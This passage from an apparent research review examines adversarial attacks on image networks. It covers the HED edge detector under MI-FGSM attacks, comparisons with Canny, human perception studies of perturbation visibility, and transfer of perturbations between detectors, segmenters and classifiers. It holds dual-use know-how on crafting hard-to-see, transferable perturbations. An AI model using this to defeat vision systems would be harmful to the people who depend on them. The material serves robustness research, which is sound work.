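In *Holistically-Nested Edge Detection*, Xie and Tu (2015) built HED from the VGG16 classifier. They cut off its final layers, which combine the features into one label for the whole image, and kept the five stages of convolutions before them. At the end of each stage they added a side output, which predicts an edge map from that stage's features. HED enlarges the five maps to the size of the image and uses learned weights to combine them into a sixth, fused map. The final prediction is the average of all six maps.

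In later stages, each prediction depends on a larger square of pixels, but the predictions are further apart. The receptive field in the table is the width of this square.

| Map | Receptive field | Spacing of predictions | ODS F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side output 1 | 5 pixels | 1 pixel | 0.595 |
| Side output 2 | 14 pixels | 2 pixels | 0.697 |
| Side output 3 | 40 pixels | 4 pixels | 0.738 |
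| Side output 4 | 92 pixels | 8 pixels | 0.740 |
| Side output 5 | 196 pixels | 16 pixels | 0.606 |
| Fused map | | | 0.782 |

HED's first side output has a receptive field of only 5 pixels and performs about as well as Canny. The gains come from the middle stages, which have larger receptive fields, so HED's advantage over a hand-designed detector depends on its use of context.

### Why the training loss does not work for every attack

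About 90% of the pixels in a typical photograph are not on an edge, and Xie and Tu weight the rare edge pixels more heavily to offset this. With $p_i$ for the predicted edge probability at pixel $i$, the loss for one side output is

$$-\beta\sum_{i\,\text{edge}}\log p_i-(1-\beta)\sum_{i\,\text{non-edge}}\log(1-p_i),$$

where β is the share of non-edge pixels in the reference map. If that share is 90%, each edge pixel counts nine times as much as each other pixel.

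This weighting makes the loss useless to an attacker whose target map contains only edges or no edges. If the attacker wants HED to mark every pixel as an edge, the target has no non-edge pixels, so β is zero. The first sum then has a weight of zero and the second has no pixels, so the loss and its gradient are zero for every image. Cosgrove and Yuille point out this problem for targets full of edges. By the same formula, an empty target also fails, because β is then 1, the first sum has no pixels and the second has a weight of zero.

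They therefore gave both sums a fixed weight of one half, but this reduced the influence of true edges, which are rare, on the attack. To compensate, they thickened the reference outlines with a radius of 3 pixels, which turns a one-pixel line into a seven-pixel band. The thickening strengthened two of their four attacks, the untargeted one and the one that inverts the edge map.

### Four goals and their results

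All four attacks use MI-FGSM, the sign-step method with momentum, and take ten steps of two grey levels each with a momentum factor of 0.5. The untargeted attack raises the loss for the true edge map. The other three each lower the loss for a false map: an empty one to suppress edges, a full one to create them, or an inverted one that swaps edge and non-edge pixels.

Cosgrove and Yuille ran the attacks on the 200 test images of BSDS500. Without an attack, HED had an ODS F-score of 0.775. The table gives its score under each attack at five budgets, which are measured in grey levels.

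| Attack | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 0.720 | 0.680 | 0.636 | 0.588 | 0.545 |
| Inverted map | 0.728 | 0.637 | 0.445 | 0.332 | 0.312 |
| Suppress edges | 0.752 | 0.731 | 0.702 | 0.645 | 0.573 |
| Create edges | 0.756 | 0.726 | 0.684 | 0.642 | 0.580 |

Even a change of one grey level per value has a measurable effect. At a budget of 4, the attack with the inverted target lowers HED's score far below the 0.600 that Canny, a much simpler method, achieves on unaltered photographs.

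The untargeted attack and the inverted target are both meant to erase true edges and draw false ones, yet their results differ strikingly. Cosgrove and Yuille do not explain this gap, but the gradients may. At a true edge pixel with predicted probability $p$, the untargeted attack pushes the network's raw score down with a strength of $(1-p)/2$, and the inverted target with a strength of $p/2$. Under the untargeted attack, an edge that HED detects with a probability of 0.95 gets a push of 0.025, while an edge that HED already misses, at 0.05, gets 0.475. The inverted target swaps these two values. So the untargeted attack pushes hardest on pixels that are already wrong, as PGD does on segmentation networks, while the inverted target pushes hardest on those that are still right.

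The same weighting may explain why the untargeted attack does slightly better at a budget of 1. A change this small can probably flip only the pixels the network is unsure about, so effort spent on confident ones is wasted.

Suppressing or creating edges everywhere seems to do much less damage. Cosgrove and Yuille attribute this to the averaging of side outputs and to non-maximum suppression, which thins each band of high probabilities to the line where they peak before scoring. HED's raw output changes more than the scores do. The ODS score probably contributes too, because it uses whichever threshold works best across the dataset. If an attack halved every edge probability, halving the threshold would restore the same edge map and the score would not change. A system with a fixed threshold chosen on ordinary images would lose many of its edges. The table may therefore understate the harm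 these two attacks could do in practice.

F-scores near 0.3 also overstate how well the detector works. If 10% of pixels are edges, a detector that marks every pixel as an edge has a recall of 100%, a precision of 10% and an F-score of 0.18. HED scores little more than that under the attack with the inverted target. According to Cosgrove and Yuille, the precision-recall curves are inverted because HED has become more likely to mark non-edges as edges and edges as non-edges.

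An attacker can also choose which edges the network draws. In one example with a perturbation budget of 8, HED drew a contrived pattern when given a photograph of a bighorn sheep, but a single example doesn't establish a success rate. Perturbations made for HED also worsen the performance of classifiers and segmentation networks.

All these attacks were short, and a longer one might lower the scores in the table further. The paper's preprint suggests trying DAG, which ignores pixels that already match the target, but Cosgrove and Yuille found that ordinary sign steps were enough to fool HED.

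### Strong edges and weak ones

The attacks usually failed to remove unambiguous edges. In a photograph of a buffalo, the attacks left the outline of a high-contrast leg intact, but they fooled HED on the boundary between a mountain and the sky, which takes more context to detect.

The budget explains some of this. With a budget of 8, the attacker can darken the bright side of an edge by 8 grey levels and brighten the dark side by 8, which reduces the difference by at most 16. A difference of 100 levels shrinks to 84 and remains obvious, but a difference of 20 shrinks to 4 and the edge nearly vanishes. HED does more than compare neighbouring pixels, but its early layers still receive most of the contrast of a strong edge.

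Cosgrove and Yuille instead propose that edges are rare and so contribute little to the evenly weighted loss. That could matter for the untargeted attack, but it fits the suppression attack poorly, because there each pixel influences the perturbation in proportion to its predicted edge probability. If 100 edge pixels have a probability of 0.9 and 900 other pixels have a probability of 0.05, the edge pixels provide two thirds of the total influence, despite being a tenth of the image. Edge contrast seems the better explanation.

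### Are the deeper side outputs easier to attack?

Cosgrove and Yuille also aimed the inverted target at one side output at a time, and report that attacking outputs 2 to 5 is more effective than attacking output 1. They offer two possible reasons. A deeper output depends on more of the network's weights, which gives the attack more to exploit. It also depends on more of the image, so the attacker can combine many more small changes. A prediction with a receptive field 5 pixels wide depends on 75 colour values, while one with a receptive field 196 pixels wide depends on more than 115,000.

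However, the F-scores printed with their precision-recall curves show the opposite trend. Attacking output 1 left an F-score of 0.32, the lowest of the five. Attacking outputs 2 and 3 left 0.33 and 0.34, and attacking output 4 or 5 left 0.37. All five are close to the 0.312 that the attack on the full loss achieved at the same budget of 16, so an attacker can do nearly all the damage through any one output. The reasoning about receptive fields is plausible and agrees with the weakness of edges that need context, but these scores do not support the claim that the deeper outputs are easier to attack.

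### Have the edges only moved?

An attack could raise the loss without hiding any outlines. Outlines in the reference maps are only a few pixels wide, so if HED drew an outline correctly but a few pixels too far left, the edge map would be wrong both where the outline should be and where it was drawn. The loss would be high, but a person looking at the edge map would still see the right shapes.

In their supplement, Cosgrove and Yuille tested whether the attacks had shifted the detected edges. They measured the probability that HED detects an edge at each distance from the nearest true edge, averaged over the test images. A shift of, say, 5 pixels would make the probability rise again around that distance, but none of the four attacks produced such a bump. This is good evidence against a uniform shift, but weaker evidence against shifts of many different sizes, which could average into a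 gradual slope.

The scoring procedure counts a predicted edge as correct if it lies within 0.75% of the image diagonal from a true edge, or about 4 pixels in a 320 by 480 photograph. Moving every line by 2 or 3 pixels would therefore hardly change the F-score, so shifts that small cannot account for a fall from 0.775 to 0.332.

### Canny under attack

The Canny detector has no trained weights. It smooths the image, measures how steeply the brightness changes, thins the result to lines and applies two thresholds. It often measures the steepness with Sobel operators, which subtract a weighted sum of three pixels on one side from the same sum on the other, with weights of 1, 2 and 1. For a vertical edge with a brightness difference of $h$, the response is $4h$. A perturbation that changes each of the six pixels by up to $\epsilon$ can change the response by at most $8\epsilon$, the same as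 the response to an edge with a brightness difference of $2\epsilon$. Smoothing averages pixels, so it cannot enlarge the perturbation.

An attacker with a budget of 8 can change Canny's steepness measurement by at most 64 units. No comparably small limit is known for HED. Canny's weak point is its thresholds, because a slight change can turn a response just below one of them into an edge. Canny also keeps a faint line only where it connects to a strong one, so changing a few pixels could add or remove a longer stretch.

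Borji (2020), in *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, argues that moderate, imperceptible perturbations hardly change edge maps. *Edge-Based Learning for Improved Classification Under Adversarial Noise* (2025), however, shows brain scans whose perturbations are almost invisible in the image but easier to see in its Canny edge map. Both can be true if the scans contain large smooth areas, where the only candidates for edges are weak responses near a threshold.

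Borji also compared Canny with HED by training a separate classifier on each detector's edge maps. On 500 photographs from ten ImageNet classes, the HED classifier was 79.3% accurate. Five steps of PGD at a budget of 8, computed through both the classifier and HED, reduced this to 0.3%. On Canny edge maps of the same altered photographs, the Canny classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 54.8%.

The gradients came from HED, so this result does not show whether Canny would survive an attack aimed at it. Because Canny's yes-or-no decisions provide no useful gradient, an attacker needs a differentiable stand-in. For handwritten digits, Borji used a small network trained to imitate Canny's output. The attack fooled the stand-in, but the altered digits mostly failed to fool a classifier that used the real Canny edges. Borji attributes the failure to Canny's binary output, but the stand-in may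 instead have been too poor a copy.

*Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* thus does not show how well Canny withstands a better-designed attack. *Can Shape Structure Features Improve Model Robustness Under Diverse Adversarial* (2021) reports that classifiers using edges from either Canny or RCF, a neural edge detector, remained vulnerable to sophisticated attacks adapted to the defence. In response, it introduces a modified detector called Robust Canny. These experiments measure the accuracy of a classifier that receives the edges, not how well the edge map matches human outlines, so their results cannot be compared with HED's fall in F-score.

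### Newer edge detectors

Edge detectors based on transformers and diffusion models now score about 0.86 to 0.87 on BSDS500, well above HED. There seem to be no published white-box attacks on their edge maps, and most of the evidence for this task comes from HED, a 2015 network. The newer detectors' higher scores on unaltered images don't show that they are robust, since HED also beat Canny easily until it was attacked. A transformer backbone alone would probably not protect an edge detector, since it did not protect SegFormer in segmentation.

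Diffusion models would be harder to test because they typically produce their output by starting from random noise and removing it over several passes. An attacker would have to backpropagate through all the passes and average over different starts. If a simpler attack had little effect, the reason could be poor gradients rather than a robust model.

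## Whether people can see the changes

Writers on adversarial attacks use "imperceptible" to mean that a change is numerically small, that a viewer cannot detect it, or that it does not alter what a viewer reports. A calculation can support the claim about size, but detection has to be tested on viewers, and the claim about reports requires people to do the network's task on altered images. One of these claims can be true when another is false. For example, a viewer who notices grain all over a photograph may still have no trouble pointing to the person's left wrist.

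Xie and colleagues write that the small size of DAG's perturbations "guarantees the imperceptibility" of the changes, but they did not test whether people could see them.

### Measures of the change

For a perturbation δ with $n$ colour values, the usual measures of size are

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2},\qquad \text{RMS}=\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sqrt n}.$$

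The budget ε limits the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value, so it is the same whether one value changes by that amount or all of them do. The L2 norm includes every change but grows with the size of the image. Changing every value by one grey level gives an L2 norm of 55 in a 32 by 32 colour image and 518 in a 299 by 299 one. The root-mean-square (RMS) change does not depend on image size in this way, and it never exceeds the L∞ norm.

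None of these measures takes account of what the picture looks like where the change falls. The structural similarity index, SSIM, does. It compares the two images in small windows and averages the results, and identical images score 1. In its common form, the score for a window is

$$\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{xy}+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean brightness, $\sigma^2$ the variance and $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance of the two windows. $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants, and $C_2$ is usually 58.5 for pixel values from 0 to 255.

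Suppose an attack raises half the values in a window by 8 grey levels and lowers the other half by 8, in a pattern unrelated to the picture. The mean stays the same and the variance rises by 64. In a patch of clear sky with a variance of 4, the score is (8 + 58.5)/(8 + 64 + 58.5), or 0.51. In a patch of grass with a variance of 900, it is 0.97. The L∞ and L2 norms are identical in both patches, but the change makes the sky visibly grainy and is hard to see in the grass. To score 0.97 in the sky as well, the attack could change the values there by only about 1.5 grey levels.

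A newer measure, LPIPS, compares the features a trained network computes from each image, using weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. Lower values mean more similar images.

### What the attacks on each task measure

Xie and colleagues measure "perceptibility" by adding the squared changes of a pixel's three colour values, averaging over the pixels and taking the square root, with values scaled from 0 to 1. The result is $\sqrt3$ times the RMS change per colour value. DAG's perturbations had a perceptibility of 0.0026 on the AlexNet-based segmentation network and 0.0029 on FCN-VGG, so the RMS change was only about 0.4 grey levels. A perturbation with a budget of 16 can have a perceptibility of at most $\sqrt3\times16/255$, or about 0.109, roughly 40 times as much.

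Cisse and colleagues also use the word "perceptibility", but their formula does not specify how to treat the three colours. Their value of 0.0048 for the converged Houdini attack on pose estimation equals 1.2 grey levels if they averaged over colour values, but 0.7 if they added the colours as Xie and colleagues did. Other papers use "perceptibility" for the share of viewers who notice a change, so readers have to check how each paper defines the word before comparing values.

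SSIM values need the same caution. The converged Houdini attack on pose had an SSIM of 0.9987. In the same paper, a targeted attack on a segmentation network had a measured perturbation of 0.0392, which is between 6 and 10 grey levels, and still had an SSIM of 0.9937. But *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports a mean SSIM of 0.892 for attacks with a budget of 8, and *RAID* (2025), which tests detectors of AI-generated images, reports 0.85 at that budget. Differences between the images could explain part of this gap. The settings used to compute SSIM also affect the scores. For example, if the pixel values run from 0 to 1 but the constants are still those for 0 to 255, every score moves towards 1.

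The attacks on the edge detector HED have much lower scores. At a budget of 16, Cosgrove and Yuille measured a mean SSIM of 0.760 for the untargeted attack, 0.754 for suppressing edges, 0.684 for the inverted edge map and 0.675 for creating edges. The L2 norm of the change was 9% to 11% of the image's L2 norm. They acknowledge that the eye can perceive some of these perturbations.

*RAID* shows how quickly both measures worsen as the budget grows:

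| Budget | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| 32 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

For comparison, the 2026 study of vision-language models, which answer questions about images, measured two harmless edits. Cropping two pixels and resizing the image gave an LPIPS of 0.074, slightly more than the 0.067 for the study's attacks at a budget of 8. Saving the image as a nearly lossless JPEG gave 0.006. Neither study claims that its perturbations are invisible. In the vision-language study, close inspection revealed the change in a minority of the images.

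### Do the measures match human vision?

*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers on attacks and found that 27 limited the change with a norm on pixel values. About half of the 27 did so because earlier papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that such norms match human perception.

An experiment tested the assumption with three photographs, of a panda, a macaw and a cat. Participants used the arrow keys to strengthen a perturbation until they could just notice it, and they could return to the original at any time. The 34 trials took 33 minutes on average. Of 68 recruits, 42 passed the attention checks.

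If a norm matched perception, each photograph would have one threshold in that norm, whatever the pattern of the change. The medians contradict this.

| Photograph | Change | Median threshold, grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| Panda | FGSM pattern | 4.0 (mean absolute change) |
| Panda | Every value moved towards mid-grey | 9.5 |
| Macaw | PGD pattern | 2.0 (RMS) |
| Macaw | Every value moved towards mid-grey | 8.5 |
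| Cat | 288 red values at random places | 62 |
| Cat | 288 red values around the eyes | 37 |

People noticed the gradient patterns at less than half the size at which they noticed an even loss of contrast. A gradient perturbation is therefore easier to see than a smoother change of the same size.

Whether people notice a change also depends on where it is. In the panda image, participants noticed the loss of contrast at 6 grey levels when it affected only a central square, compared with 9.5 when it affected the whole picture. By any pixel norm, the change to the square should be harder to notice, since the square contains about a ninth of the values. Sen and colleagues suspect that the square's border stood out against the black-and-white animal.

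SSIM and distances between Inception V3 features did not match perception either. When participants first noticed the change to the macaw, the feature distance was 13.6 for PGD and 1.8 for scattered red dots. This test put feature distances at a disadvantage because the PGD attack targeted Inception V3 itself. LPIPS could do better when it uses a network other than the one under attack. The pixel 3-norm, the cube root of the summed cubed changes, approximated perception best in the experiment, but the values at which participants noticed a change still varied considerably.

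Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019) found a similar mismatch in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*. Twenty students and researchers picked the altered images that looked closest to an original, and their ranking differed from the ranking by L1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes).

### Detection by viewers

Shah and colleagues ran the only viewer test among the studies of attacks on segmentation, pose and edges described so far. They showed 36 people 31 pairs of photographs, always with the original on the left and the altered copy on the right. They mention no time limit. Participants rated each pair 1 if they saw no difference, 2 if they saw a difference that did not annoy them and 3 if the difference annoyed them. The researchers then fitted a bell curve to the ratings and calculated the probability that a viewer would perceive the change.

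The published probabilities are too low for the smaller budgets. At a budget of 4, the average rating was 1.44. If every rating that reported a difference was a 2, then 44% of the ratings reported a difference. If every such rating was a 3, then 22% did. The published probability of 17% is below this range. The last column of the table gives the results of the same calculation for every budget.

| Budget | Average rating | Published probability | Share implied by the average |
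|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 | 1% | 7–14% |
| 2 | 1.15 | 1% | 8–15% |
| 4 | 1.44 | 17% | 22–44% |
| 8 | 1.96 | 48% | 48–96% |
| 16 | 2.54 | 78% | 77–100% |
| 32 | 2.86 | 98% | 93–100% |

Budgets of 1 and 2 have almost the same average, so some participants probably reported differences they could not see. Pairs of identical images would have shown how often this happened, but every pair contained an altered copy.

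Shah and colleagues also conclude that the attacks do not interfere with human performance. This is plausible at these perturbation budgets, but their test cannot support it because participants rated how visible the changes were and did not try to locate joints.

Side-by-side comparison is a demanding standard, because someone viewing a deployed system's input rarely has the original. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people recruited online to judge images without labelled originals beside them. Each person saw ten bird photographs in five versions each, with budgets of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8. Participants almost always missed the change at a budget of 1, but reported it more often than not at 4 and in over 80% of cases at 8.

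Redgrave and Czajka also attacked classifiers on photographs from the same collection. Attacks with a budget of 1 reduced the accuracy of an undefended ResNet-50 from 73.7% to 0.15%, and a DenseNet-121's from 76.9% to 0.05%. This is strong evidence that a change can defeat a classifier and go unnoticed by a viewer who is looking for it.

Other viewers were worse at spotting changes, even with larger budgets. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) describes noise meant to stop image generators from learning a person's face. Volunteers who tried to pick out the altered photographs performed at chance level with a budget of 4. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants looked at 25 altered and 25 unaltered images in random order. They flagged 42% of the altered images at a budget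 of 16 and 27.4% at a budget of 8.

The results at a budget of 8, over 80% in one study and 27.4% in the other, probably differ for several reasons. Redgrave and Czajka first showed their participants an example of a strongly altered image, which taught them what to look for. Four out of five of their images were altered, so a participant inclined to answer "perturbed" would usually be right. Participants also saw each photograph in several versions, which they could compare from memory. The studies also used different attacks, and bird photographs often have smooth, blurred backgrounds, where noise is easy to see.

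A detection rate is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate. If viewers flag 42% of altered images, they can see something if they flag only 10% of unaltered ones, but they are guessing if they flag 42% of those too. In the 2026 study, accuracy on unaltered images was also lower at a budget of 8 than at 16, which is consistent with guessing at the smaller budget.

That study's comparison of four attacks is even harder to interpret. Ten participants saw 40 images, all altered with a budget of 16. The researchers told them that exactly half were altered and asked them to pick out the 20 altered ones. Participants chose 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the remaining two. Because everyone had to choose half the images, the four rates must average about 50%, so they rank the attacks by visibility but don't measure how many of the changes people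 would detect.

*SCOOTER* (2025) proposes a more careful procedure. Each participant rates how strongly 106 images have been modified, without knowing which are real. Six of the images are attention checks, of which three are heavily corrupted and three have written instructions on them. The ratings of the real images provide the missing baseline.

The viewer tests support calling attacks imperceptible in ordinary viewing at budgets of 1 and 2, although a PGD pattern with an RMS change of 2 was at the median threshold for the macaw picture. At 4, visibility depends on the picture and on whether the viewer can compare it with the original. At 8, the most common budget in the experiments on segmentation and pose, calling an attack imperceptible is not justified without a viewer test of that particular attack. At 16, most people see the change when the original is beside the altered picture,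 but many miss it otherwise.

At a budget of 2, CosPGD still ruins segmentation, although edge detection holds up better. Ten gradient steps left the multi-person pose system HigherHRNet with 2.6% of its average precision, and even a budget of 1 left it with 7.8%.

### Attacks designed to be hard to see

Changes are easier to see in smooth areas than in textured ones, so an attacker can give each colour value its own budget $\epsilon_i$. Under the linear estimate, the best step is then $\epsilon_i\operatorname{sign}(g_i)$, which raises the loss by $\sum_i\epsilon_i|g_i|$. Suppose half the values lie in smooth areas with a budget of 2, the other half lie in textured areas with a budget of 14, and the gradients are equally large in both. The loss then rises by as much as it would with a uniform budget of 8. The largest change is nearly twice as big, but the perturbation may be harder to see.

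*IAP* (2025) applies perceptual constraints to patch attacks, which confine the change to one region of the image. The method accounts for visibility both when choosing the patch's location and when optimising the pixels. In a test, 28 people with a background in machine learning identified the altered image in 4.2% of the pairs, compared with 94.5% for an ordinary patch attack.

The difference is large, but the 4.2% does not show that participants were unable to tell the images apart, because they could also answer that both images looked clean or that both looked altered. The rate therefore measures how often they were confident enough to choose a side. Someone forced to choose between left and right would be correct half the time by guessing, and a test of that kind might have revealed some ability that this one missed.

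Attackers can also make large pixel changes and try to keep the image looking natural. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) presents two such attacks, one that changes an image's colours and one that changes its texture. Online workers saw an altered image and its original for three seconds and chose the more realistic one. They chose the altered image 47.6% of the time for the colour attack and 43.3% for the texture attack. A rate of 50% would mean that they could not tell the two images apart.

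With at least 6,000 judgements per attack, the standard error is about 0.65 percentage points if the judgements are independent. Both results are then more than three standard errors below 50%, so the workers could recognise the originals slightly better than chance. They were judging realism, which is a more lenient test than looking for any difference, because a car in a different colour can still look real.

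Salamati and colleagues used human judgement as the perceptual constraint instead of a mathematical measure. Their attack produces up to 20 candidate images, a viewer picks the five closest to the original, and an evolutionary search generates new candidates from those five without using gradients.

### Effects on what people report

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether perturbations change people's answers. They computed the perturbations on ten networks at once, after adding a layer that imitates how the eye blurs images away from the centre of gaze. Their 38 participants saw each image for about 60 to 70 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and chose between two classes such as cat and dog.

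Participants made more errors on the altered images than on unaltered ones. A control used the same perturbation flipped upside down, to test whether reduced image quality alone caused the errors. Participants made fewer errors with the flipped version, so the pattern itself influenced their answers. When the picture showed neither of the two classes they could choose between, participants chose the class the attack targeted more often than expected by chance.

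The perturbation budget was 32, large enough for the changes to be easy to see on a screen, and people viewed the images for a small fraction of a second. The experiment therefore shows that a visible perturbation can mislead people who only glimpse the image. With more time, people recognise such images correctly.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit and used budgets from 2 to 16. They showed people two altered versions of a photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even when the photograph showed something else. Participants chose the version altered towards "cat" in slightly but reliably more than half of cases, even at a budget of 2.

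A small bias in forced choices is a much weaker effect than a recognition error. Someone who picks one picture of a vase as the more cat-like still knows that it is a vase, whereas a network given the same image may classify it as a cat. But the result shows that such changes can have some effect on people, even at a budget where most viewers would not notice them.

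## Transfer between networks trained for different tasks

The perturbations that slightly influenced human viewers came from classifiers, because gradients cannot be computed through a human visual system. Perturbations can also transfer between networks trained for different tasks. If a pattern computed on an edge detector also makes a classifier fail, an attacker can make a system fail without knowing its weights or even its task.

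Researchers test cross-task transfer by computing a perturbation on network A, adding it unchanged to network B's input images, and measuring how far B's score falls. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) treats transfer between architectures, tasks and datasets as separate properties. Most experiments change two or three of these at once, so when an attack transfers poorly, researchers can't tell which change weakened it.

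A change of 16 grey levels may cost B a few points whatever its pattern, so the test also needs a control of equal size. The usual control is the same perturbation with its pixels shuffled. Write $S_B$ for B's score, $\delta_A$ for the perturbation made on A, and $\pi(\delta_A)$ for its shuffled copy. The damage that comes from the arrangement of the changes is

$$S_B\big(x+\pi(\delta_A)\big)-S_B\big(x+\delta_A\big).$$

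A sign step computed on A can raise B's loss far more than random noise does, even if the two networks' gradients agree only slightly. Under the linear estimate, the step raises B's loss by $\epsilon\sum_i\operatorname{sign}(g^A_i)\,g^B_i$. If the entries of B's gradient all have the same size and a share $q$ of the signs agree, this is $2q-1$ times the rise from a direct attack on B. In the earlier example with 150,528 pixel values, the direct step raised the loss by 4.7 and random noise typically changed it by 0.012. If 55% of the signs agree, the loss rises by 0.47, about 39 times the effect of noise, and the probability of the right class drops from 90% to 56%.

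### Segmentation and object detection

An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and names it. Its usual score is mean average precision (mAP), which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results over the classes.

Xie and colleagues designed DAG to attack detectors as well as segmentation networks. The detectors they attacked were versions of Faster R-CNN, which proposes boxes and then classifies each one, so DAG can attack the label of each box as it attacks the label of each pixel. But changing the image also changes the proposals, and the network may classify the new boxes correctly. Xie and colleagues therefore had the detector keep about 3,000 overlapping proposals per image instead of about 300, and attacked those that matched an object, so that most new boxes would be close to one they had already attacked.

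They then exchanged perturbations between two detectors and two segmentation networks, using 687 PASCAL VOC images. The table gives mAP for the detectors and mIoU for the segmentation networks, both as percentages.

| Perturbation from | Detector, ZFNet | Detector, VGG | Segmentation, AlexNet | Segmentation, VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.83 | 68.88 | 35.73 | 54.87 |
| Detector, ZFNet | 5.14 | 66.63 | 31.74 | 51.94 |
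| Detector, VGG | 54.96 | 7.17 | 34.53 | 43.06 |
| Segmentation, AlexNet | 55.61 | 68.62 | 4.04 | 54.08 |
| Segmentation, VGG | 55.24 | 56.33 | 33.99 | 4.10 |

Perturbations made for either of the two VGG networks lower the other's score by about 12 points, between a fifth and a quarter of the loss from a direct attack. Between networks of different designs, the loss ranges from 0.3 to 4 points. The largest of these losses occurs when perturbations made for the ZFNet detector are applied to the AlexNet segmentation network, and ZFNet is itself a modified AlexNet.

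In these tests, changing the design weakened the attack more than changing the task did. Within segmentation, Xie and colleagues found that the perturbation from the VGG-based FCN reduced the score of a VGG-based DeepLab from 70.72% to 45.16%, but that of a ResNet-101-based DeepLab only from 76.11% to 73.98%. The loss was about 26 points with the same design and task, 12 with the same design and a different task, and 2 with a different design and the same task. "Design" here covers more than architecture, because networks built on VGG normally start from the same ImageNet-trained weights. These tests can't separate the effect of the shared architecture from that of the shared starting weights.

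The perturbations from the VGG detector had a root-mean-square size of only about 0.2 grey levels, and those from the VGG segmentation network about 0.4. Rounding the pixels to whole grey levels would probably remove much of these perturbations, but the experiment is still the cleanest evidence available on whether invisible perturbations can transfer between tasks.

The cross-task table has no shuffled control, but in the detector-to-detector tests, shuffled sums of two perturbations lowered no network's score by more than about half a point, so noise of this size has very little effect.

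Xie and colleagues also added perturbations from several networks together. They suggest that different designs produce roughly orthogonal perturbations. If $r_A$ is orthogonal to B's gradient, then

$$g_B\cdot(r_A+r_B)\approx g_B\cdot r_B ,$$

and adding $r_A$ does not weaken the attack on B. The results fit this. The sum of all four perturbations left each of the four networks with a score between 4.5% and 5.9%, although its root-mean-square size was only about 0.6 grey levels.

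The same sum of four perturbations reduced the mean average precision of an unseen detector, R-FCN with a ResNet-101 backbone, from 80.20% to 64.52%. Each perturbation alone lowered it by 3 to 6 points. Two of the four came from detectors, which weakens the result as evidence for cross-task transfer. The test also used only 110 images for 20 classes, so a few objects could considerably change a class's average precision.

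### From an edge detector to classifiers

Cosgrove and Yuille tested transfer across a larger change of task. They computed perturbations on the edge detector HED with a budget of 16 and gave the altered ImageNet photographs to standard classifiers. ImageNet has no reference edge maps, so they used HED's own output as the reference for the untargeted attack. The attack that creates edges everywhere does not need a reference edge map.

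The table shows the percentage accuracy of five classifiers. The last two columns give results for ordinary perturbations, computed on a classifier with the same method, budget and number of steps.

| Classifier | Unaltered | HED, create edges | Same, shuffled | Made on VGG16 | Made on ResNet34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 71.3 | 15.9 | 65.1 | 2.3 | 65.8 |
| ResNet18 | 68.9 | 30.3 | 64.3 | 64.0 | 59.8 |
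| ResNet34 | 72.8 | 36.4 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 0.5 |
| ResNet50 | 75.6 | 37.2 | 71.4 | 71.4 | 67.9 |
| ResNet152 | 78.0 | 45.9 | 74.9 | 74.9 | 72.0 |

The edge perturbation halves ResNet50's accuracy, while a shuffled copy of it lowers accuracy by about 4 points. When the attack randomly resizes the image during the computation, a common way to improve transfer, it lowers ResNet50's accuracy slightly further, to 35.0%.

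An attack's effect on HED is a poor predictor of its effect on other networks. Of the four edge attacks, the one that creates edges everywhere reduced HED's F-score the least at this budget, but it was one of the two most harmful to classifiers. The untargeted attack reduced HED's F-score more but left ResNet50 with 46.2% accuracy. The F-score may miss much of the disturbance inside HED because the edge map is thinned before scoring.

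Cosgrove and Yuille also attacked HED's side outputs one at a time, using the version with resizing. Perturbations made on the first output, which has a receptive field only 5 pixels wide, left ResNet50 at 52.3%. Those made on the third left it at 38.9%, and those on the fifth at 44.0%. Attacking all the outputs together was the most effective.

The same perturbations lowered the mIoU of the segmentation network DeepLabv3+ on PASCAL VOC from 0.822 to 0.553, while the shuffled copy lowered it only to 0.775. So the attack degraded segmentation less than classification, and the network still outlined many objects. Random resizing, which had slightly strengthened the attack on the classifiers, weakened it on DeepLabv3+ (mIoU 0.603).

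Another target was a ResNet50 trained to rely less on texture, using both ordinary photographs and copies repainted in the style of artworks. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 74.1%, similar to that of the ordinary ResNet50. It was more accurate than the ordinary network under the attack that creates edges (48.8% against 35.0%) but less accurate under the untargeted edge attack (41.0% against 46.2%).

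In the opposite direction, from classification to edge detection, Cosgrove and Yuille found that perturbations made on ResNet18 left HED's F-score unchanged, and concluded that transfer works in one direction only. One classifier is weak support for that conclusion. ResNet18 has a different design from HED, and the obvious classifier to test was VGG16, from which HED was built. Perturbations made on the related ResNet34 also barely affected other classifiers in the table, so perturbations made this way may have transferred poorly to any network.

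### Weights, visibility and spatial frequency

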